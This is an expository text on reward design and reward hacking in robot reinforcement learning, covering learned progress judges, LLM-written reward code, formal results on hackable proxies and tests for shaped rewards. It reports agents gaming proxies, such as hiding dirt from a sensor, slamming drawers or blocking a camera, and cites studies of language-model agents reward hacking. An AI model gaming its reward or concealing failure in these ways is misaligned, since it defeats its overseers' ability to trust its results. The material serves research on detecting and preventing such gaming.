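The first pattern resembles the robot hand that blocked the camera, because in both cases hiding the evidence can be enough for a good score. But the four examples vary in strength. A score of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 is not high, and the scoring model gave the video of the cans only 0.35 out of 1 for matching the instruction. Li and colleagues also found that rewards stayed within a narrow range during training. The examples are therefore clearer evidence of what the scoring models failed to detect than of a policy learning to exploit it.

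Li and colleagues built a stricter judge. A vision-language model first describes the video without knowing the task, so that the instruction doesn't influence what it reports. It then compares its description with a fixed list of requirements and checks doubtful frames again. A formula combines the ratings for the task (T), physics (P) and visual quality (V):

R = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

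If a sharp, physically plausible video shows a robot failing completely, T = 0 and P = V = 1, so its reward would be 0.3. A final rule therefore sets the reward to 0 if the task clearly failed or if essential parts of the video are impossible to verify.

This rule made the largest difference. The judge gave a positive reward to 48 of 60 clips of failed or unverifiable tasks without the rule, and to none with it. It also gave some reward to all 20 clips that showed real progress. With a different underlying model, the rule reduced the number of wrongly rewarded clips from 51 to 3.

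The two general-purpose models gave positive rewards to all 60 clips. That count may exaggerate how badly they did, because even the worst clip gets a positive number on a scale from 1 to 5. The reference labels came from an automatic system. Li and colleagues had also used the same clips while developing their judge, so it may do worse on new videos. They did not test whether the judge improves robot control.

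### Learning from success and failure

A designer can also derive a dense reward from the robot's own successes and failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add an extra term to a sparse success reward:

r = success reward + λ × log(w⁺ / w⁻)

Here w⁺ is how often the robot took this action in this state during past successes, and w⁻ is how often it did so during past failures. The weight λ scales the extra term, and a cap keeps the logarithm within fixed limits.

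If the robot pushed the front of the drawer at a certain step in 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. If it pushed the side of the cabinet in 5% of its successes and 50% of its failures, the ratio is 0.1 and its logarithm is −2.30. Real robots almost never repeat exactly the same state, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish successful from failed attempts and calculate the ratio from its output.

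They proved that the extra term doesn't change which behaviour is best if the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Success is then still possible after repeating an action that was part of an earlier success. The proof doesn't cover cases where the same push sometimes slides a chair into place and sometimes topples it.

The proof also uses separate estimates for each step of the episode, while the experiments used one classifier for all steps. That classifier may give the same score to a gripper at the drawer handle at step 20 and at step 180, so in principle the robot could earn reward by waiting there. But each such failed attempt becomes a new example of failure, which should lower the score for waiting.

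With this reward, a pretrained vision-language-action model reached 90% success on four simulated tasks in about half as many steps as with the sparse reward. A real robot also learned to open a drawer with more than 80% success, but it did not improve when it practised with the sparse reward alone. A person judged whether each real-robot attempt had succeeded. The method needs some successes to learn from, and it would also learn from any mistakes in those judgements.

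In *DrS*, Mu and colleagues trained a similar classifier for each stage to score progress within that stage. For the grasping stage, attempts that got past the grasp were positive examples and attempts that got no further were negative ones.

They wanted a reward that other robots could reuse. Many earlier methods trained a classifier to distinguish a robot's attempts from expert demonstrations. As the robot improves, the two become harder to tell apart, and the classifier ends up scoring both at about one half. Successes and failures remain different however good the robot becomes, so a classifier that separates them is still useful after training.

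Mu and colleagues tested the reused rewards on three families of simulated tasks with more than 1,000 variants. New robots learned faster with these rewards than with sparse ones, and on some tasks the reused rewards worked about as well as hand-written ones. For opening a cabinet door, the designer had to write only two yes-or-no tests to identify the stage, instead of more than 100 lines of reward code.

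### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can write the reward function itself if the robot or simulator provides the necessary measurements. Zhang and colleagues describe *Eureka*, an early system of this kind, which used feedback from training a policy to improve the code. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, added comments from people. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. Text2Reward's loop worked as follows:

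1. A designer described the robot and objects as a set of Python classes, and a user gave an instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
2. GPT-4 wrote a dense reward function.
3. A program ran the code and sent any error messages back to GPT-4. This reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.
4. A simulated robot trained on the reward.
5. The user watched videos of the robot and described what was wrong, and GPT-4 revised the code.

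For the chair task, the user commented that the chair should stay standing. The reward code included terms that penalized the distance between the grippers and the chair, added a bonus of 2 for getting within 10 cm of an upright chair, and subtracted 5 if the chair tilted by 36 degrees or more. A designer reading this code can see that a chair leaning at 35 degrees would escape the tilt penalty, and can change the threshold. A similar gap would be much harder to find in a neural network.

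The error messages in the third step reveal only code that fails to run. Code that runs can still reward the wrong thing, and in this system a person had to notice that from the videos. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot was supposed to lie down but did so upside down. The user explained which way up its body should be, and the next version of the reward corrected this. Xie and colleagues also note that a robot told to open a cabinet might pull the edge of the door instead of the handle, which is more likely to cause damage. A user could miss this if the damage wasn't visible in the video.

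On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on the generated code did about as well as robots trained on expert-written rewards, or better. The comparison measured success rates and learning speed but not how often a robot earned a high reward in an unintended way, so the other four tasks cannot be taken as cases of specification gaming. More recent code can still have this problem. The Reward Design Agent's robot, for example, held a charger in front of the socket, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

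### What accuracy on recorded videos leaves open

Training can make a progress model's rare errors common. Suppose the model gives a high score to one in every 1,000 failed attempts by an untrained robot. A designer who checks 500 recorded failures has only about a 39% chance of seeing such an error. A robot that makes 20,000 failed attempts of the same kind would receive about 20 mistaken high scores, and each would make the rewarded movement more likely. If the robot eventually makes that movement in half of its attempts, the model is wrong about half of them, even though it hasn't changed.

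Accuracy on recorded videos therefore shows how well a model scores behaviour like that in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test on successful demonstrations alone can't distinguish a model that measures progress from one that measures elapsed time. They recommend including failures, pauses, reversals and recoveries in the test as well.

Another useful test is to pair a video with the wrong instruction. If a video of a robot closing a drawer gets the same rising score when the instruction is to tuck in a chair, the model is responding to the movement rather than the task. Designers can also include videos in which something blocks the view of the result, to check whether the model labels them as impossible to judge.

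A model that passes all these tests may still fail on behaviour that appears only during training, so the designer also has to train a robot on the model's reward and compare the scores with a separate success check. A high success rate shows that the reward was useful for that robot and task, but not that its progress estimates were accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that the result also depends on how the robot explores and on its policy. A robot that starts with a good policy may succeed despite a faulty reward, and another robot could exploit the same fault.

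## How harder optimisation widens the gap between reward and task

Training can turn a progress model's rare mistakes into common ones, and it can also magnify the effect of a small difference between a hand-written reward and what the designer wants. Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy reward and the one that exactly matches the intended task the true reward. A longer training run, a larger network or finer control of the motors usually raises the return under the proxy reward. The return under the true reward often also rises at first, but it may later fall.

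### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return under the proxy reward, J₁, but lowers the expected return under the true reward, J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Whether one exists depends on which policies the robot could use.

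Suppose a drawer is 30 cm open and the robot can close it gently at 1 cm per step, slam it at 10 cm per step, or open and close it ten times at 3 cm per step. The table gives each policy's return under three of the proxy rewards from earlier sections, with a discount factor of 0.99. The last column is an invented score for how well each policy does what the designer wants.

| Policy | Closing movements only | Closing minus opening | Closing minus opening, with a speed penalty of 0.15v² | Intended task |
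|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes gently | 26.0 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 10 |
| Slams | 29.7 | 29.7 | −14.9 | 4 |
| Opens and closes ten times | 136.4 | 13.0 | −103.9 | 0 |

The first proxy reverses the intended order completely. The second puts the repeated opening last but still ranks slamming above a gentle close, so it is hackable too. The third ranks all three policies in the intended order, so it is unhackable as long as the robot has no other policies.

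But the robot could also stand still, which earns 0 under the third proxy, more than slamming the drawer does. If the designer would score an untouched open drawer at 1, the proxy and the intended task now rank slamming and standing still differently.

A reward can leave something out without being hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

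### The theorem and its exceptions

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are very rare. Their main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies, then at least one of these conditions holds:

1. One of the rewards is trivial, which means that every policy in the set has the same expected return under it.
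2. The rewards are equivalent, which means that they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.
3. The set contains no open set. An open set is one in which every policy can have its action probabilities changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

Potential-based shaping falls under the second exception because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Considering only policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains an open set.

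The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of discounted visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the return rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and a small enough step from any point in an open set stays inside the set.

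A finite set of policies may not contain a policy at the end of that step. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs an extra condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The theorem fails with only two policies, for example, because two rewards that each distinguish them either rank them the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes the rewards hackable.

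The theorem implies that almost any drawer reward that is not equivalent to the true one will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. It doesn't show how large the error is or whether training would lead the robot to those policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a real robot, because its joint angles vary continuously.

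### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how far training actually goes wrong. Their agents controlled cars on a simulated highway, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and played the Atari game Riverraid. None of these tasks involved robot manipulation. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds:

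| Kind of fault | Example from the highway | Equivalent for a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right goals with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Too small a penalty for the drawer's speed |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed instead of commute time | Force on the drawer front instead of the drawer's position |
| Scope: measuring only part of the situation | Monitoring speed only near the merge | Penalising collisions only at the robot's base |

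They then trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of those it fell abruptly. On the highway, small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road. Larger ones stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. The average speed rose, but the stopped car never arrived and the average commute became longer.

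An abrupt change is hard to predict from weaker agents and hard to detect afterwards. Pan and colleagues tried to flag faulty policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, but each detector they reported performed at about chance level on at least one task.

More precise control of the cars also widened the gap, lowering the true reward while leaving the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, but larger networks did not. The proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have found little wrong.

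One of the five cases, the diabetes patient, is debatable. The proxy was health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. The larger networks used more insulin but reduced the patient's risk, and many designers would consider that a better result.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explained in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. Early in training, the agent can improve in many directions, and the one that raises the proxy often also raises the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches a limit on what is possible and has to change direction. From then on, the only changes that still raise the proxy may lower the true reward.

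The drawer task shows the same pattern. Learning to close the drawer gently, as the designer intended, raises the robot's proxy return under the closing reward from 0 to 26.0. Once the robot shuts the drawer every time, it can increase that return only by shutting the drawer sooner. Slamming adds 3.7 to the proxy return but lowers the intended score from 10 to 4.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments and found that in 19.3% of them, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens with robots.

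More recent work on language models shows that greater ability doesn't always widen the gap. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on a faulty reward in simple grid environments. The visible reward rose while the hidden one stayed flat or fell, and using larger models didn't solve the problem. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

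These results are compatible. A strong coding agent can use its general knowledge to work out what a specification is for, while training on a faulty reward reinforces whatever behaviour earns that reward. A robot trained from scratch lacks that general knowledge and can learn what the task is only from the reward.

### A cleaning robot with a measurable gap

In most tasks, nobody can measure the gap between proxy and true reward exactly, but Osei designed the room with the dirt and the rug to make this possible. The room is a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and one bin. In each of 40 steps, the robot can move in one of four directions, use its vacuum or cover dirt with a rug. The vacuum picks up dirt or empties it into the bin, and the robot can carry only one piece at a time.

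The proxy is the sensor score, which rises by 1 whether the robot picks up dirt or hides it. The true reward is 1 for each piece delivered to the bin. Osei's first robot trained for 500 episodes and learned to hide dirt.

The proposed repair comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Osei used a softer version that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward:

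training reward = change in sensor score + shaping − 2 × cost

The robot loses 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the last step. Covering a piece now brings a reward of 1 and penalties of 2, so the robot does better by leaving it alone.

| Final test | Proxy only | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
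| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The sensor score was the same before and after the repair, so it could not have revealed the difference.

Osei also proved an exact relation for this room:

rise in sensor score = pieces delivered + total cost

Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered, or picked up and kept. Each piece covered or kept adds 1 to the cost. If a program ended the episode before the cost could exceed a limit K, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in sensor score minus K. Osei did not test this stricter version. It would also allow a robot to do nothing, since the sensor score would then not rise.

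The repaired robot did not entirely stop exploiting the sensor. It never covered dirt, so its remaining cost of 1 must come from a piece it was still carrying at the end, although the paper says it abandoned none. Discounting may help explain this, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after a pickup is worth only 0.98 at the time of the pickup, slightly less than the reward of 1 for the pickup itself.

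The baseline figures don't quite match either. The room starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a score of 23 means three pieces disappeared from view, but Osei's accounts list only two. A third piece the robot picked up and kept would explain the difference.

The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the repaired robot also trained for 300 more episodes, with half of each training batch drawn from demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, which made the robot's performance fall back towards the baseline. Like the first robot, the repaired one encountered only one layout.

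A larger problem is that the repair needs information that designers often lack. In this room, anyone who knows the sensor score and the cost can calculate the number of deliveries, so penalising the cost is almost the same as rewarding the true task. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) similarly argue that constrained reinforcement learning in general replaces the difficulty of writing a reward with the difficulty of writing the constraints.

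### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the designer to list exploits. The designer starts with a reference policy that behaves acceptably, such as one trained on demonstrations, and penalises the robot for behaving too differently from it. The idea is that the proxy reward is a good guide to the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind when writing it, but may be a bad guide to other behaviour.

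"Correlated Proxies" measures how well a proxy reward tracks the true reward by the correlation r between them, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy's. This test is less strict than the one used by Skalse and colleagues, because a proxy can rank many policies wrongly and still pass if optimising it improves on the reference policy.

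For a proxy with a positive correlation, they proved that

(J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(J_P(π) − J_P(π₀)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ the reference policy, R the true reward and P the proxy. J is the average reward per step, weighted by the discount factor, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

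χ² = sum of μ² / μ₀ over all states and actions, minus 1

where μ is the share of its time that the new policy spends taking a given action in a given state, and μ₀ is the reference policy's share. In words, the true reward is certain to improve if the gain in proxy reward is larger than a penalty for new behaviour. The penalty is smaller if the proxy is more accurate.

The bound applies only if the reference policy already does, at least occasionally, everything the new policy does. The rarer a skill is under the reference policy, the more the proxy reward has to rise before the bound guarantees an improvement. Suppose r is 0.8 and the robot learns to spend 10% of its time pushing a chair correctly, with no other change in how it divides its time. If the reference policy already spent 2% of its time this way, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.34 standard deviations. If the reference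 policy spent only 0.01%, the required rise is 6.0 standard deviations, and if it never pushed a chair correctly, the bound gives no guarantee.

This makes the method better suited to a robot that starts with demonstrations than to one trained from scratch, as in ReLMoGen. The penalty also can't distinguish a useful discovery from an exploit, because both are new.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on Pan's traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks, a language model and a small gridworld about watering tomatoes. On the highway task, the reference policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38, training with the penalty raised it to −1.15, and training on the true reward raised it to −0.93.

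Many systems penalise changes from the reference policy in the probability of each action, but small changes in action can add up to very different states. In the diabetes task, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states and actions visited led to an improvement over the reference policy in that task, but penalising changes in action probabilities did not.

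These results use the penalty strength that worked best. A designer would have to estimate it, because calculating r requires the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound, but the correlation still places no limit on how bad the true reward could be where the reference policy never goes.

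A designer can also stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training when further changes in behaviour would add too little proxy reward to be safe. In their tests, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### The wrong drawer

The closest test in robot manipulation uses learned rewards rather than hand-written ones. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. The starting policy opened it in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They trained this policy on scores from RoboMeter, one of the progress models that RARM's designers had compared with their own. As a control, they trained it on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

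| Change after training, in percentage points | RoboMeter | Simulator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Failed and opened the upper drawer | +10.9 | +1.6 |

A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. If success were all that mattered, this would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. On a real arm, the share of attempts that ended with the wrong drawer open rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with RoboMeter, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

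Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best policy when training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. On average, RoboMeter gave successes a score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts would become more common even though successes score highest, because both would displace the low-scoring failures.

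Keeping the trained policy close to the starting policy doesn't solve this problem, because the starting policy already opens the wrong drawer fairly often. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the increase.

They could also predict the problem before training by checking whether wrong-object attempts scored above the attempts they would replace. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, although they made two of them after training. In a block-stacking task, the method flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two.

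### What a direct test would look like

Some of the general results apply to shaped manipulation rewards more directly than others. The ranking argument behind the theorem applies readily, as the drawer table shows, but it does not establish how often gaming occurs. Pan and colleagues showed that optimisation can fail abruptly, but their tasks involved no contact between a robot and an object. Luo and colleagues studied real contact, but their reward failed because a model confused two drawers. A reward calculated from the middle drawer's position would avoid that mistake, though it could still reward slamming or repeated opening.

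For hand-written rewards, an experimenter could train robots to close drawers and tuck in chairs under several rewards chosen in advance: one that gives credit only for forward progress, one that also penalises setbacks, one with an approach term and one with a speed penalty. Each reward would need a control group trained on the true outcome, which a simulator can measure directly. That outcome should include the furniture's final position, the impact speed and any movement of other objects.

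The experimenter would then vary one kind of optimisation at a time, such as training length, network size, the number of motor commands per second or the distance allowed from the starting policy. Several runs at each level would show whether a fall in the true outcome was a trend or chance. The experimenter would also need to include robots with very little training, because a robot cannot slam the drawer until it has learned to reach it.

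If the true outcome kept rising with the proxy at every level of optimisation, the reward would be safe to optimise at least that far. If the true outcome rose and then fell, the peak would show where to stop. Comparison with a control group trained on the true outcome would show whether the reward caused the decline, since unstable training could make those robots worse too.

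## Designing and testing a shaped reward

Many of the failures described so far come from a few decisions, such as whether a setback lowers the robot's reward and what ends an episode. A designer can find many faults before any training by making these decisions in a sensible order and then testing the result on paper. Different studies support different steps of this procedure, but none tests the whole sequence.

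### Write the success check first

The check might require the drawer to be within 1 cm of shut, the chair to be upright and within 5 cm of its place, and both to be still. It should also limit how fast the robot may push either one. A designer who writes the check after training may be tempted to accept whatever the robot has learned.

The success check should still hold when the episode ends. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained simulated robots on household tasks and recorded both whether a robot ever passed the check and whether it still passed at the end. For closing a fridge, the rates were 86.8% and 25.0%. In 61.8% of episodes, the robot shut the fridge and then exceeded the limit on collision force. The researchers had kept the version of each policy that passed at some point in the most episodes, which ignored what the robot did after passing.

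A success check covers only what the designer thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters lava, terrain its designer never considered. The reward function produces an arbitrary value for lava, so the robot might drive into it. Similarly, a tidying robot could pass its success check after shutting a drawer on a power cable.

### Find out whether the robot needs shaping

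The designer can run the starting policy a few hundred times and count how often it passes the check. If it succeeds in 5% of 200 attempts, the robot has about ten successes to learn from, and a sparse reward may be enough. If it never succeeds in 200 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1.5%, and the designer can add shaping or use a substitute such as demonstrations or easier starting positions.

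Designers often shape a reward without first checking whether the sparse one is enough. In an experiment in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 29 of 30 participants shaped their reward, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the sparse one.

A single success rate can also be misleading, because all ten successes might come from rooms where the chair started almost in place. The designer should count successes separately for each layout.

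### Reward changes to the furniture before the robot's position

The success check depends on the state of the furniture, so the first shaping term should too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give the rule that a reward should measure outcomes and not prescribe how to achieve them. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed broke this rule. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Similarly, rewarding a robot for holding its gripper at a drawer's handle could discourage it from pushing the drawer front, which may be easier.

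A reward based only on the furniture gives the robot no feedback until it touches the furniture. If the robot rarely touches the drawer, the designer can add an approach term, preferably a potential-based one. The furniture term also doesn't measure how the robot moves the drawer, so slamming it counts as progress.

### Charge for setbacks, then set the stages and the ending

A shaped reward should subtract as much for each centimetre of progress the robot undoes as it added for making that progress. Otherwise, a robot rewarded for closing a drawer can earn more by repeatedly opening and closing it. This rule covers only changes that the program measures, so if the program tracks only the drawer, the robot loses no reward for scratching a chair as it passes.

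Next, the designer should compare the returns for continuing and for waiting at each point where the reward changes or the episode ends. If the robot earns a reward at every step for the current state of the furniture, stage levels keep it from losing reward when it moves on. If it earns rewards only for changes, waiting earns nothing and stage levels are unnecessary. In both cases, an error in detecting the end of a stage can still reward the robot for work it hasn't done.

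Some owners may also care about the order of the sub-tasks. Once the drawer is shut and the chair tucked in, a reward calculated only from the current state and action cannot depend on which was done first. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that two levels of reward can express more than a single reward of this kind. One level rewards the choice of the next sub-task and can depend on the previous one, and the other rewards how the robot carries out the current sub-task. For two pieces of furniture, it is simpler to add a record of finished sub-tasks to the state.

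### Put a price on side effects

The designer lists the ways the robot could do harm and gives each one a penalty in the same units as progress. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit, because people already have some idea of what a repair costs. Alternatively, the designer can set a separate limit on damage, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

Two penalties can cover the same harm. If the reward penalizes both the drawer's speed and the force of its impact, a slam triggers both penalties, and the designer may not notice how large the combined penalty is. Harms that no penalty covers still don't reduce the reward.

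### Rank behaviours before training

The designer can test the finished formula without a robot by ranking several behaviours in order of preference and calculating the return for each. If the returns give a different ranking, the reward is faulty.

The example below uses a 200-step episode and a discount factor of 0.99. The drawer is 30 cm open, the chair is 40 cm out of place, and the robot needs 40 steps to reach the drawer and another 40 to get from there to the chair. The three reward functions are:

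- **Closeness:** 2 for every step that the gripper is at the drawer or chair, plus 1 for each centimetre that either moves towards its goal. Moving it back costs nothing. The episode ends when both are in position, even if the chair has tipped over.
- **Signed progress:** 1 for each centimetre towards the goal and −1 for each centimetre away from it.
- **Priced progress:** signed progress minus 0.15v² at each step, where v is the speed of the drawer or chair in centimetres per step. Tipping the chair costs 150. The robot earns 20 once both jobs are done and the chair is upright.

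The table lists the behaviours from best to worst in the designer's view.

| Behaviour | Details | Closeness | Signed progress | Priced progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes both | Moves the drawer and chair at 1 cm per step and finishes at step 150 | 85.1 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| Closes only the drawer | Moves it at 1 cm per step, then stays beside it | 124.4 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| Hovers | Reaches the drawer and never moves it | 107.0 | 0 | 0 |
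| Opens and closes repeatedly | Shuts and reopens the drawer eight times at 3 cm per step | 191.3 | 8.1 | −64.2 |
| Slams and tips | Moves both at 10 cm per step; the chair tips over at step 87 | 44.4 | 37.0 | −81.7 |

For example, the robot that finishes both jobs earns signed progress on steps 41 to 70 and 111 to 150. Its return is

(0.99⁴⁰ − 0.99⁷⁰) / 0.01 + (0.99¹¹⁰ − 0.99¹⁵⁰) / 0.01 = 17.4 + 11.0 = 28.4

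Under the closeness reward, finishing both jobs ranks fourth because it ends the episode and so stops the rewards. Slamming ranks last, as the designer wants, but only because it ends the episode even sooner. The signed progress reward fixes the repeated opening but ranks slamming first. The priced reward matches the designer's ranking.

The calculation also helps to set the size of a penalty. If the penalty for tipping the chair were only 50, slamming and tipping would have a return of −39.6 and rank above repeated opening. The penalty has to exceed about 108 for repeated opening to rank higher, as intended.

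Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward and a person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. The five behaviours make ten pairs, and the priced reward gets all ten right and scores 1. The other two rewards each get five right and score 0. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a reward that favours repeated opening from one that favours slamming, so the designer also needs to look at which pairs are wrong.

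The same paper proves that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged in endless episodes if the behaviours being compared start from the same distribution of states. In a 200-step episode, the potential must also be zero at the end. A designer could then add a potential-based approach reward to any of the three rewards in the table without changing its ranking.

Some evidence suggests that the score helps people. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for pairs of recorded landings and which landing an expert preferred, but only six people also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The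 groups were very small, and the 20% implies that one reward worked well and the other four almost never did. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

### What the ranking leaves out

A reward can rank every listed behaviour correctly and still rank an unlisted one too high. Suppose the robot finishes both jobs at 2 cm per step instead of 1. The furniture then has four times as much kinetic energy, but the return under the penalised reward is 29.3, slightly more than the 28.6 for the slower, gentler robot. The faster robot scores higher because the success bonus is worth more when it comes earlier. Without the bonus, the gentler robot's return would be 24.1 and the faster one's 22.9. Raising the weight of the speed penalty from 0.15 to 0.2 would also put the gentler robot ahead.

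The order can also depend on the discount factor. Without discounting, repeated opening has a return of −216 under the reward with penalties and ranks last, below slamming and tipping at −185. With discounting, the two swap places, because the penalties for repeated opening continue until the end of the episode and discounting shrinks the later ones. The designer should repeat the calculation whenever the discount factor changes.

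The ranking also doesn't show how much risk the robot will accept. Knox and colleagues test this with three outcomes: a safe choice B, a gamble that succeeds, C, and a gamble that fails, A. The reward is indifferent between the safe choice and the gamble when the probability of success, p, satisfies

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

where G is the return. For the tidying robot, the safe choice is to shut the drawer and leave the chair, which earns 14.8. Trying the chair earns 28.6 if the robot succeeds. If the robot pushes gently but the chair tips halfway, at step 130, the return is −21.1. The formula gives p = 0.72, so the robot gains by trying the chair even if it tips it in a quarter of attempts.

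Few owners would accept that. To make the robot leave the chair alone unless it succeeds 99% of the time, the penalty for tipping would have to be about 5,000. But with that penalty, a robot that tips the chair in half its attempts early in training would learn to avoid the chair. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

Finally, the test compares finished behaviours but doesn't measure how easily the robot can learn them. A robot that starts from scratch might never learn the behaviour at the top of the table.

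### Eight checks from driving

Knox and colleagues include the ranking test and the risk test in their eight sanity checks for reward functions. They developed the checks using self-driving cars as their example, but most apply to other tasks. The examples in the table adapt them to tidying.

| Problem to look for | Example for the drawer and chair |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The robot earns a reward for staying near the handle, with no separate reward for the task |
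| Wrong order of preference | Slamming earns more than closing gently |
| Wrong level of risk | The robot gains by trying the chair even if it often tips over |
| Learnable loophole | The trained robot keeps reopening the drawer and earns more by doing so |
| Missing outcome | Breaking a glass on the table costs nothing |
| Outcome counted twice | Separate penalties for speed and impact both charge for one slam |
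| Trial-and-error design | The designer changes the weights until one robot succeeds |
| Incomplete description | The designer hasn't written down the time limit or the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

Published rewards did badly on the checks. Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine driving rewards, and seven of them gave a higher return to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked. All nine gave a higher return to driving than to staying parked even for a car that drives only as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

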